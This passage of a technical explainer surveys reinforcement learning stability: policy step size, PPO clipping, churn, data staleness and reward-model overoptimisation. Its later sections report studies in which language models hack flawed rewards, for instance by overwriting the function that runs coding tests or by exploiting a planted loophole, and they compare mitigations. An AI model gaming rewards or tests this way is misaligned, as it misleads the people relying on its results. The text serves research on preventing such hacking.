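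Kakade and Langford turn this into a guarantee. Let A be the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, and let m be the largest size that this advantage reaches in any single state. Performance then changes by at least

α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγm/(1 − γ(1 − α))]

The term with A is the expected gain, and the term with m is a penalty for ending up in different states. The table shows the result for made-up values of γ = 0.9, A = 0.1 and m = 0.2, with performance scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

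| Fraction α | Guaranteed change in performance |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | +0.0023 |
| 0.017 | +0.0080 |
| 0.037 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.089 |

When the bound is negative, the theorem no longer rules out the policy getting worse, but the policy may still improve. At α = 1 the bound is −2.6, which guarantees nothing on this scale.

An agent rarely knows m, so Kakade and Langford also give a step that needs only A and the largest possible reward R. Setting α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R). In the example, α is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125, so improving by 0.1 could take 80 updates even if A stayed the same. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) gives a worst-case limit of 72γV²/ρ² updates before the method stops, where V is the largest possible value and ρ is a tolerance. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1% of V, that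 limit is 648,000. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that shrinking α in proportion to 1/(k + 2) at update k gives a better guarantee than the original way of choosing it.

The method is hard to use with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. The agent would instead have to keep every past policy and choose among them at random. The fraction α also limits how much the policy changes in each update, but not how much it changes in total. After 1,000 updates with α = 0.0025, the original policy would account for 8% of the mixture.

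### Trust regions and clipping

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, directly limits how much the policy's behaviour changes in each update. It maximises the estimated improvement while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies below a set limit. PPO replaces this limit with a clipping band, which takes less computation.

Recent work suggests that clipping only weakly limits how far the policy moves. *KLip-PPO* (2026) proves that the clipped objective is equivalent to a KL penalty on each sample, with a weight that jumps at the edge of the clipping band. It also cites earlier experiments in which other features of PPO programs, not clipping, kept the policy close to the old one. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also states that PPO cannot enforce a strict trust region, and that updates that raise PPO's training objective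 often lower the reward the agent collects.

The choice of limit also affects results. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) sets the clipping band from an estimate of the KL divergence, r − 1 − log r, where r is the probability ratio. Capping this estimate at 0.07 lets r range from 0.671 to 1.422, so an action with a probability of 30% can fall to about 20% or rise to about 43% before clipping applies. On a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, this estimate worked better than the other KL estimates tested.

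### Policy churn

Clipping also applies only to the actions in the current batch. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so an update based on corridor trips can change what the robot does in the ward. These unintended changes are called policy churn.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured policy churn, the change in an agent's preferred actions after an update, in agents that play Atari games. These agents have no separate policy and simply take the action with the highest estimated value. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for another. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. Each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states after scores had stopped improving,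 so most of these changes probably served no purpose. Churn stayed high when the researchers held the training data or the critic's targets constant, and fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear model.

Some churn helped, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries more things. In many games the agents still learned well without the small share of random actions normally used for exploration. Taking actions from a slow copy of the network, refreshed every 120,000 frames, removed much of the churn from the agent's behaviour and sometimes lowered its score. With neither churn nor random actions, learning often collapsed. A copy refreshed at least every 1,000 updates or so kept most of the benefit, so exploration needs far less churn than these agents produce.

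*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) shows how churn builds up when there is a separate policy. Unintended changes in the critic push the policy in the wrong direction, and those in the policy alter the critic's targets. In PPO, churn can also break the clipping limit undetected. If one update raises an action's probability by a factor of 1.15, and a later update on other states raises it by another factor of 1.1, the total is 1.265, above the usual limit of 1.2.

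Their remedy draws a second batch of states at each update and penalises the policy for changing its behaviour in those states. They tested it on simulated robots, using PPO with networks four times wider than normal. The table gives average returns over six runs.

| Task | PPO | PPO with churn penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d | 3,795 | 4,668 |

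PPO usually performs worse as its networks grow, and Tang and Berseth found that a smaller step size reduced this problem. The churn penalty helped at both the normal and the smaller step size in almost all cases, so slower learning did not fully replace it. But the penalty also restrains the policy, and they did not compare runs in which the policy moved the same total distance. In TD3 and a similar algorithm, penalising the policy's churn often helped, but penalising the critic's churn helped only slightly.

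### Updating the policy less often

TD3 came out of an experiment on value estimates in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. TD3's critic learns from targets computed partly with a target network, which is a slow-moving copy of the critic. Each update moves the copy a fraction τ of the way towards the current critic. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) compared copies that moved at different speeds. With a fixed policy, the value estimates ended up similar at every speed. With a learning policy, fast-moving copies made the estimates diverge wildly. The policy shifted towards actions that the critic overestimated, and those actions were then used to compute the critic's next targets.

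Fujimoto and colleagues therefore update the policy once for every two critic updates and set τ to 0.005, so the copy needs about 200 of its own updates to close 63% of the gap between it and the original. TD3 also uses a second critic to reduce overestimation and adds noise to the actions used to compute the critic's targets. The table shows average returns over ten runs with and without the delay. "Baseline" is the same program without any of TD3's three changes.

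| Task | TD3 | TD3 without delay | Baseline | Baseline with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,591 | 8,401 | 7,589 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 2,408 | 1,062 | 1,465 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 4,696 | 2,362 | 2,460 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 3,754 | 564 | 896 |

Removing the delay lowered Hopper's return by 27%. Ant's return fell by 10%, but TD3's returns on that task had a standard deviation of about 1,000 between runs, so chance could explain the difference. The other two tasks barely changed. Adding the delay to the baseline helped on three tasks and hurt on HalfCheetah. These results support the delay only modestly, but it also saves computing time by halving the number of policy updates.

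The delay also slows the target networks, which TD3 updates at the same time as the policy, and this may account for some of the benefit. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce the critic's errors further, but kept it at two because too few policy updates would cripple learning. A delay of two has since become the convention, and *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses it to train an underwater robot that follows pipelines.

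### Training in separate phases

PPO normally makes the same number of passes over each batch of experience for the policy and the critic. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) lets these numbers differ. In the policy phase, separate policy and critic networks train on new experience for a number of rounds. An auxiliary phase then trains the critic further on all the stored data. The policy network also learns to predict values in this phase, which teaches it useful features, while a KL penalty keeps its behaviour close to what it was.

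On a set of 16 games, PPO did best with three passes over each batch. When Cobbe and colleagues varied only the policy's passes, one pass was almost always best or close to it. PPO's extra passes therefore seem to help by training the critic. More passes in the auxiliary phase also helped, up to about six. Running that phase too often hurt performance, probably because it interfered with the policy's learning.

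This is some of the best evidence that the policy should learn less from each batch than the critic does, but it has two limits. Cobbe and colleagues think the features the critic shares with the policy mattered more in these games than the critic's accuracy. They also note that extra policy passes would help again if the step size were very small, so the policy evidently needs to change by a certain amount per batch, whether in one pass or several.

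Cobbe and colleagues also replaced PPO's clipping with a fixed KL penalty and got very similar results, after scaling the rewards so that returns had about the same spread in every game.

### A delayed policy that still failed

Slowing the policy does not always produce a good critic. In *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) trained a simulated controller to steady a spacecraft that had captured a piece of debris, using a critic step size ten times the policy's. In the simplest version, the critic's temporal-difference errors stayed high, the controller kept its turning forces near their maximum, and the spacecraft never settled.

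In the next version, Liu and colleagues froze the policy while the critic trained alone, then updated it only once every several steps. They give the length of the freeze as both 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and the interval between policy updates as both 5 and 10 steps. They also added a target network with τ = 0.005. The critic's errors fluctuated less but remained high, and the controller still failed.

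To find out why, they plotted how the policy's objective changed with its parameters. The surface was steep in one direction and almost flat in another, so the policy drifted along the steep direction until the turning forces reached their limit and it could no longer correct the spacecraft. A policy that learned more slowly would presumably follow the same slope and reach that point later. Two further versions reduced the influence of large errors and divided all costs by 10. The critic's errors then fell, perhaps partly because the costs were smaller, but control failed again.

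The study covered one task and changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the delay. It does show that a long head start, infrequent policy updates and a tenfold difference in step size don't guarantee an accurate critic or a working policy.

### When the policy outruns its data

In language-model training, the policy can also be newer than the data it learns from. Some answers take much longer to write than others, and waiting for the slowest one leaves computers idle. Many developers therefore use one group of machines to write answers with a copy of the policy, while another group keeps updating the policy. By the time an answer reaches training, the policy has changed. This delay is called data lag or staleness.

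Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested how much lag training can tolerate. They trained language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varying the policy's step size and the number of updates between refreshes of the copy of the policy that generates the answers. They used GRPO, which has no critic. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

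| Updates between refreshes | Step size 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Stability depended on the lag (the number of updates between refreshes of the copy) multiplied by the step size, not on the lag alone. This product roughly determines how far the policy moves before the copy is refreshed. Training was stable when the product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and it collapsed at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above. Further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model were stable at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the lag therefore means roughly halving the step size to keep training stable.

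A smaller step that doesn't bring the product below the limit only delays the collapse. In every run that failed, the step sizes had added up to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ by the time of collapse. Some of these runs improved at first, so a developer who stopped at update 150 might think the smaller step had solved the problem. The rows match exactly partly because the measurements were coarse. Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the copy was refreshed, so a run with 32 updates between refreshes that "collapsed at 32" could have failed at any point before then. Most settings had only one run, although three runs of the larger model with 32 updates between refreshes gave the same collapse times. A different model with 8 billion parameters collapsed at twice the total, so each model and training setup needs its own calibration.

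*Stale but Stable* (2026) also reports a failure at a lag of 8. A run with a lag of 1 held a test score of about 0.30. An otherwise identical run with a lag of 8 reached 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. Like the runs that Song and colleagues studied, the second run looked good before it failed.

Small lags seem less harmful, but some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. *DORA* (2026) limited lag to 3 and reported almost no loss of quality. Fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers with a lag of 1 were correct 55.6% of the time, but the gap disappeared when the analysis compared problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems need longer answers, which are more likely to finish after an update, so we would expect some gap even if lag does no harm. However, the analysis used the share of correct answers both to measure difficulty and to compare the two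 groups, so the groups were almost bound to look alike. The comparison also measured only the quality of the answers, not what the policy learned from them.

### Does slowness help, or only the ratio?

One view is that slowing the policy helps only because it gives the critic time to keep up. Several results support this. Fujimoto and colleagues saw value estimates diverge only when the policy was learning. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic Method to Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Chao and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper limit on the critic's error and finds that keeping each new policy close to the last lowers that limit. If the benefit comes from the ratio of the two learning rates, speeding up the critic should work as well as slowing the policy. This fits the finding that PPO's extra passes mainly help the critic.

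But the policy's learning rate relative to the critic's doesn't fully explain why slowing the policy helps. In conservative policy iteration, a large step can do harm even when the critic knows the old policy's values exactly, because the new policy may visit different states. The data-lag experiments had no critic, and large steps still caused collapse. A more general explanation is that a policy update relies on information about an earlier policy, such as its values, the states it visited or the answers it wrote. The policy has to change slowly enough for that information to stay roughly correct, and faster critic learning updates only the values.

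An experiment can test whether slowness itself helps only if it holds the policy's total movement constant, and few experiments do. TD3's delay halves the number of policy updates, so it changes both the ratio of policy updates to value updates and the policy's total movement. The tests of phasic policy gradient and the churn penalty have the same problem. The pump experiments by Shah and colleagues came closer, because they multiplied either the policy's step size or its number of updates by the same factor.

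Song and colleagues' results allow the clearest comparison. When the copy was refreshed every 16 updates, a run with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ had collapsed by 160 updates. A run at 10⁻⁷ had not collapsed by 320 updates, when its step sizes added up to the same total. Refreshing the copy every 8 updates also prevented collapse at 2 × 10⁻⁷, without slowing the policy. The stable run at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ continued to about 3.5 times the total at which other runs had failed. These results suggest that the distance between the policy and its data matters more than slowness itself. The sum of the step sizes is only a rough measure of movement, though, because updates in opposite directions cancel out.

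Slowing the policy more than necessary also has drawbacks. Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021) note that small policy updates make learning more stable but also slow, and that they require a lot of experience. Using fresher data or a better critic, when feasible, may give the same stability without these drawbacks.

These experiments measured stability and task reward, not safety.

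## Policy speed and reward hacking under a fixed reward model

Slowing a policy's updates can keep training stable, but the policy can still learn to exploit a flawed reward. If nobody corrects the flaw, slower updates might reduce the exploitation or only delay it.

### True reward as a function of distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy trains for a long time against a frozen reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model also labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller reward models. They then used PPO to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to raise its score from one of the smaller models. That score kept rising, but the true reward rose at first and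 then fell.

One formula fitted the true reward well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current and starting policies. The constant α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β reflects how quickly it becomes misleading as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

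The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at log d = 1, or d = 2.72, where the true reward is 1.36. The true reward falls back to zero at d = 7.39. Beyond that, the policy is worse than before training, although its learned score may still be rising.

This formula does not include time. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to that number. Suppose d grows by 0.01 per update at full speed and by 0.005 at half speed.

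| Updates | d, full speed | True reward | d, half speed | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.23 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 800 | 8 | −0.32 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 1,600 | 16 | −6.18 | 8 | −0.32 |

Halving the speed moves the peak from update 272 to update 544 without changing its height. An engineer who compared the two runs at update 800 would conclude that the slower one was much safer, but at update 200 the slower one would look worse. The runs would not differ if compared at equal distance.

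A better reward model changes the curve. In these experiments, β fell steadily as the reward model grew, while α stayed about the same. In the example, lowering β to 0.25 would move the peak to d = 20.1 and raise its height to 5.0. Policy size mattered less. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes.

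The amount of human feedback also limits how far a policy can usefully move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved this for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve. The gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit. A frozen reward model has a fixed M, so the distance the policy can usefully move is also fixed, however fast it moves. When Aouad and colleagues raised M from 600 to 300,000 in experiments, the best true reward closely followed the square root of log M. However, they selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers by learned score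 rather than training a policy.

### What distance leaves out

KL divergence does not show whether a change in behaviour was good. Suppose the hospital robot takes the crowded waiting room on 10% of its trips and training raises this to 50%. The KL divergence is 0.51, and the average trip loses 0.19 of true reward. Now suppose the robot used to choose evenly between two identical lifts and training makes it always take the left one. The KL divergence is larger, at 0.69, but the robot loses no true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that a small change can make a nearby exploit common, while a large one can stay where the reward model is accurate.

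Gao and colleagues also found that true reward depended on the optimisation method. Besides PPO, they tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest learned score. Best-of-n both improved and damaged the true reward at far lower KL divergence than PPO, and its curve had a different formula, d(α − βd). PPO reached a higher peak in true reward. They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

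The exact formula is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. The argument about speed holds for any formula in which true reward depends only on distance.

In the 2022 experiments, PPO's limit on the change in each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, which suggests that something else does matter. Gao and colleagues could not explain the difference.

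### Lower learning rates against a KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested the policy's learning rate more directly. They trained language models to summarise posts, using a frozen reward model. Some runs had the usual KL penalty, and others had an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random and doesn't refer to the starting policy.

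With the entropy bonus and a step size of 10⁻⁶, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all overoptimised quickly. Reducing the step size to 10⁻⁷ kept the smallest and largest models stable, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. With a KL penalty, training remained stable at 10⁻⁶.

Even in the stable runs, the smaller step size may only have delayed the problem, because the KL divergence kept growing at a roughly constant rate. The bonus doesn't explain their stability, since the smallest model did about equally well without it at a step size of 10⁻⁷.

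A KL penalty can hold at a higher learning rate because it gets stronger as the policy moves away. To see this, suppose that the learned score rises as 1.5d and that the penalty is λ times the KL divergence, or λd². If the policy climbs the slope of the difference at speed v, then

dd/dt = v(1.5 − 2λd)

The policy stops at d = 0.75/λ, and the speed v affects only how soon it gets there. An entropy bonus doesn't stop the policy near its starting point, because the bonus grows whenever the policy gives its own answers a lower probability. Tighter PPO clipping didn't stop it either. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimised when Çağatan and Akgün clipped its updates to a range as small as 10⁻⁴.

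Where the policy stops depends on λ, which an engineer has to choose. On the curve from the worked example, λ = 0.3 stops the policy at d = 2.5 with a true reward of 1.35, close to the peak. With λ = 0.1, it stops at d = 7.5 with a true reward of −0.06. A penalty that is too weak therefore limits the distance but allows nearly all the harm. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty's strength affected only how far the policy went, not the true reward at a given distance, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

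The right distance also seems to differ between models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised badly at about the same KL divergences where the other two still did well. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so chance may explain part of this difference.

### Taking a different path

Another way to protect the true reward is to guide the policy away from places where the reward model is likely to be wrong. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) argues that many exploits are sharp peaks in the learned reward. For example, a language model judge might give a wrong answer a high score because of odd formatting. Such a small change rarely makes an answer much better, so a sharp peak is more likely to be a mistake than a broad, flat one.

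Gradient regularisation penalises the policy in regions where the learned reward is steep. The training program calculates the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how the steepness is changing, and the program uses it to turn the real update towards flatter regions. This method does not limit how far the policy can move from the starting policy.

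The table gives results for several sizes of Qwen2.5. The instruction-following figures are the percentage of answers that a GPT-4.1 Nano judge preferred to reference answers. The figures for school mathematics, where another language model supplied the reward, are the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
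| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The larger mathematics model answered 37.5% of questions correctly before training, so training it without a penalty destroyed most of its ability.

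Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but regularly replace the policy it refers to with the current one. On a summarisation task, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The share rose from 54.1% to 70.2% for a third model and fell from 82.5% to 82.0% for a fourth. On the instruction-following task, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty at the smallest model size and worse at the other two.

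Resets provide some of the best evidence that the path a policy takes during training matters. No strength of ordinary penalty matched the resets for the 1-billion-parameter model, even though in theory the ideal policy after ten rounds of resets is the same as under a single penalty a tenth as strong. Within each round, the gradient grew at first and shrank only after the learned reward had stopped rising. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. Giving the policy time to settle helped in this case, although each reset also allowed it to move further from where it started.

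Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could lead a policy to a region where the learned reward is flat but wrong. They also stopped the instruction-following runs early, based on the win rate during training, so those runs don't show what happens when training continues.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested longer training in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompt, and measured true reward on problems without the loophole.

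| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Updates in 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Updates in 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Updates in 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After one pass, gradient regularisation seemed to have prevented much of the hacking. After two, it had only delayed it.

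Restricting the direction of the updates worked better. Deng and colleagues first trained the model briefly on clean worked examples and found the main directions in which its parameters moved. During reinforcement learning, they removed the part of each update that fell outside those directions. The ordinary run was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 updates, while the run restricted to one of those directions had not reached that point after 400.

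The evidence is weaker for five and ten directions. Those runs stayed free of hacking until about update 200, and the batch sizes suggest that two passes through the data took about 190 updates, so the last column ends just before hacking began. Removing part of each update may also have slowed the policy's learning, which could explain some of the benefit. The study is preliminary and covers one model.

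### Changing the data instead of the speed

The difficulty of the training problems can also affect whether a policy hacks. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a coding task where it could earn full reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests. At the start of training, the model could solve 20% of the problems in a hard set and 49% in an easier set. All ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easier set, where hacking also began about 70 updates later.

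To check whether the easy problems had only delayed the hacking, Wong and colleagues extended those runs from 400 updates to 800. The rate of hacking on test problems barely changed, so in some runs the easy problems seem to have reduced hacking rather than delayed it. They suggest that honest solutions earned reward more often on the easier problems, which left the model with less to gain from cheating. Ten runs per set is a small sample, but claims about slower policies need this kind of test.

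Most studies record only when hacking starts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 coding runs and recorded the first update at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. That point varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem, and also between runs with identical settings. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach it sooner. Using a simulator fitted to a few runs that needed less compute, the researchers chose problem orders that let training continue 96.6% longer before that point. These orders used the same problems and loophole, so they may have only delayed hacking.

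They also found that ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. This is consistent with the benefit of easy problems, because the ordering kept all the hard problems and put them together at the end, whereas the easier set replaced some of them.

### Four ways to slow or stop a policy

Smaller steps, fewer steps, a KL penalty and early stopping can all make a policy look safer in a short experiment, but their effects differ if training continues.

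| Method | Does it limit distance? | What happens if training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | No | The policy covers the same distance later |
| Fewer steps | Yes, for a given step size | Extending the run removes the limit |
| KL penalty | Yes, if it is strong enough | The limit holds while the reference policy stays fixed |
| Early stopping | Yes, if the warning comes in time | Restarting the run removes the limit |

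Small steps and a fixed number of updates together limit how far the policy can move, roughly to the step size times the number of updates. A low learning rate can therefore seem to prevent reward hacking by itself when the limit on updates is also responsible.

Early stopping needs a good warning sign, and the learned score may not be one. In a simple example from *Critical-State RL* (2026), the learned score is 1 − e^(−θ) and the true reward is that score minus 0.15θ, where θ grows during training. The true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. Stopping when the true reward no longer improves ends training at step 9.2 on average, with a true reward of 0.560, while stopping when the learned score no longer improves ends it at step 19.0, with a true reward of 0.547.

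The late stop does little harm because the true reward falls slowly after its peak and the learned score levels off soon after. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the learned score kept rising while the true reward fell, so the same rule could have stopped training far too late.

An independent test of the task is more useful. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models began cheating about when their true reward levelled off, and two others about when theirs fell. A plateau on such a test is therefore a good reason to read the model's outputs, even if its learned score is still improving.

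Where no independent test exists, engineers can look for unusual answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares the reward model's internal representation of each new answer with those of the starting policy's answers. Hacked answers tended to be clear outliers, so a growing share of outliers can be a sign that training should stop. The measure would probably miss an exploit that the starting policy already used often, because those answers would not look unusual.

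### What a delay is worth

A slower policy gives people more chances to notice a problem before it does much harm. Suppose an engineer in the worked example measures the true reward every 200 updates and can tell when the peak has passed. At full speed, the policy may have reached d = 4.72 by the next measurement, where the true reward has dropped from 1.36 to 1.06. At half speed, it can have reached at most d = 3.72, where the true reward is still 1.28.

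Testing every 100 updates at full speed would give the same protection, because the loss depends on how far the policy moves between tests. If tests are automatic and need few resources, testing more often is probably better than slowing learning. If hospital staff need a week to watch video clips, slowing the policy's learning may be the only practical option. Timing matters even more when hacking spreads suddenly. In the ordinary mathematics run, the policy was hacking heavily within about 50 updates, so a test every 200 would have been too late.

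People can also use the time to collect new feedback. On the same curve, a policy that goes straight to d = 7.39 ends with a true reward of zero. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of retraining the reward model along the way, assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add. Under those assumptions, retraining once at the halfway point would give a true reward of 2.56.

More feedback of the old kind would help much less. Under Aouad and colleagues' proposed law, doubling the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 4%. Their theory assumes that people choose which answers to compare without knowing what the policy will do later. A delay therefore helps most when people use it to judge the policy's current behaviour. More clips of the hospital's empty corridor, for instance, would do little to correct the reward model's score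 for the waiting room.

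## Updating the reward model while the policy learns

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers from an early policy. As training continues, the policy's answers become less like those, so the scores become less reliable even though the reward model itself hasn't changed. Engineers can update the reward model by collecting new human comparisons, reweighting old ones, or training it on labels it produces itself. Using its own labels saves the cost of new human labeling but is risky.

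### Why more of the old data doesn't help

Suppose hospital staff rate the robot's trips by speed, and their rating at x km/h is 8x − x², so the best speed is 4 km/h. The early clips show speeds from 1 to 3 km/h, where faster is always better. A reward model that only multiplies speed by a constant learns a positive constant from these clips, however many it gets. The policy then keeps speeding up, and at 8 km/h staff rate its trips no higher than standing still. Clips at 5 to 7 km/h would have made the constant negative.

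*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that ordinary RLHF has this problem in general. Standard training selects the reward model with the lowest average error on the starting policy's answers, but the updates should use the one with the lowest average error on the current policy's answers. After the first policy update these are usually different models, so the policy updates are biased, and training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and computing time.

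The argument assumes that the reward model can't match people's judgement exactly. In the speed example, a model that could also use x² would recover the whole curve from enough early clips. Real reward models are far more flexible than one with a single constant, but they also have to fit human judgement, which is far more complicated than a curve.

### Weighting old comparisons

New comparisons cost money and time, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. They give each pair of answers a weight that reflects how likely the current policy is to write it:

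w = [π(A) π(B)] / [π₁(A) π₁(B)]

Here π is the current policy, π₁ is the starting policy, and A and B are the two answers. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of six. With enough data, a reward model trained on pairs weighted this way reaches the lowest error it can on the current policy's answers.

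Weighting can require an enormous amount of data. The bound on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight, and its sampling term shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight rises from 1 to 100, keeping that term constant takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. Weighting also can't make up for clips that nobody recorded. If every early trip was slower than 3 km/h, staff's opinion of 6 km/h can't be found by reweighting those trips.

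In a small two-dimensional task, Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights, and the policy came close to the best one after they had retrained the reward model twice, while ordinary PPO stalled early. For language models, they raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. After every 100,000 sampled answers, they retrained the reward model, reset the critic, and set the KL penalty's reference to the current policy instead of the starting one.

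On a summarisation task, updating the reward model while the policy learned raised the share of summaries that beat the reference from 62.9% to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs. A larger reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons and judged the results. When GPT-4.1 Nano did both instead, the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra training added about 19% to the running time.

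A further set of single runs separates the changes:

| Training method | Summaries that beat the reference |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the critic | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refresh | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refreshes | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for about two thirds of the gain, although it adds no information about what people want. It is the same change as reference resets, which another team proposed at about the same time. The rest of the gain came with the retrained reward model, but the weights were so close to equal that retraining without them might have produced much of the same improvement. The comparison doesn't include a run that tests this. A fourth refresh added only half a percentage point, so by then the old comparisons may have contained little more useful information.

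### Collecting new comparisons in rounds

Iterated RLHF instead collects new comparisons in each round. People compare answers from the latest policy, a new reward model is trained on the comparisons, and the policy is trained against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, labelled by a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. They set the KL penalty very low, which let the policy overoptimise, and ran most settings with eight random seeds.

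In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from its original version in every round, the fourth-round score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gap between learned and true scores narrowed with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

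Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as much data as one trained on the latest round alone, so the benefit could have come from the amount of data or its variety. Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data. These did only slightly better than models trained on the latest round alone, which suggests the amount mattered more. Averaging the reward models from different rounds saved some training but worked no better than using the latest model, at least with the smaller reward models.

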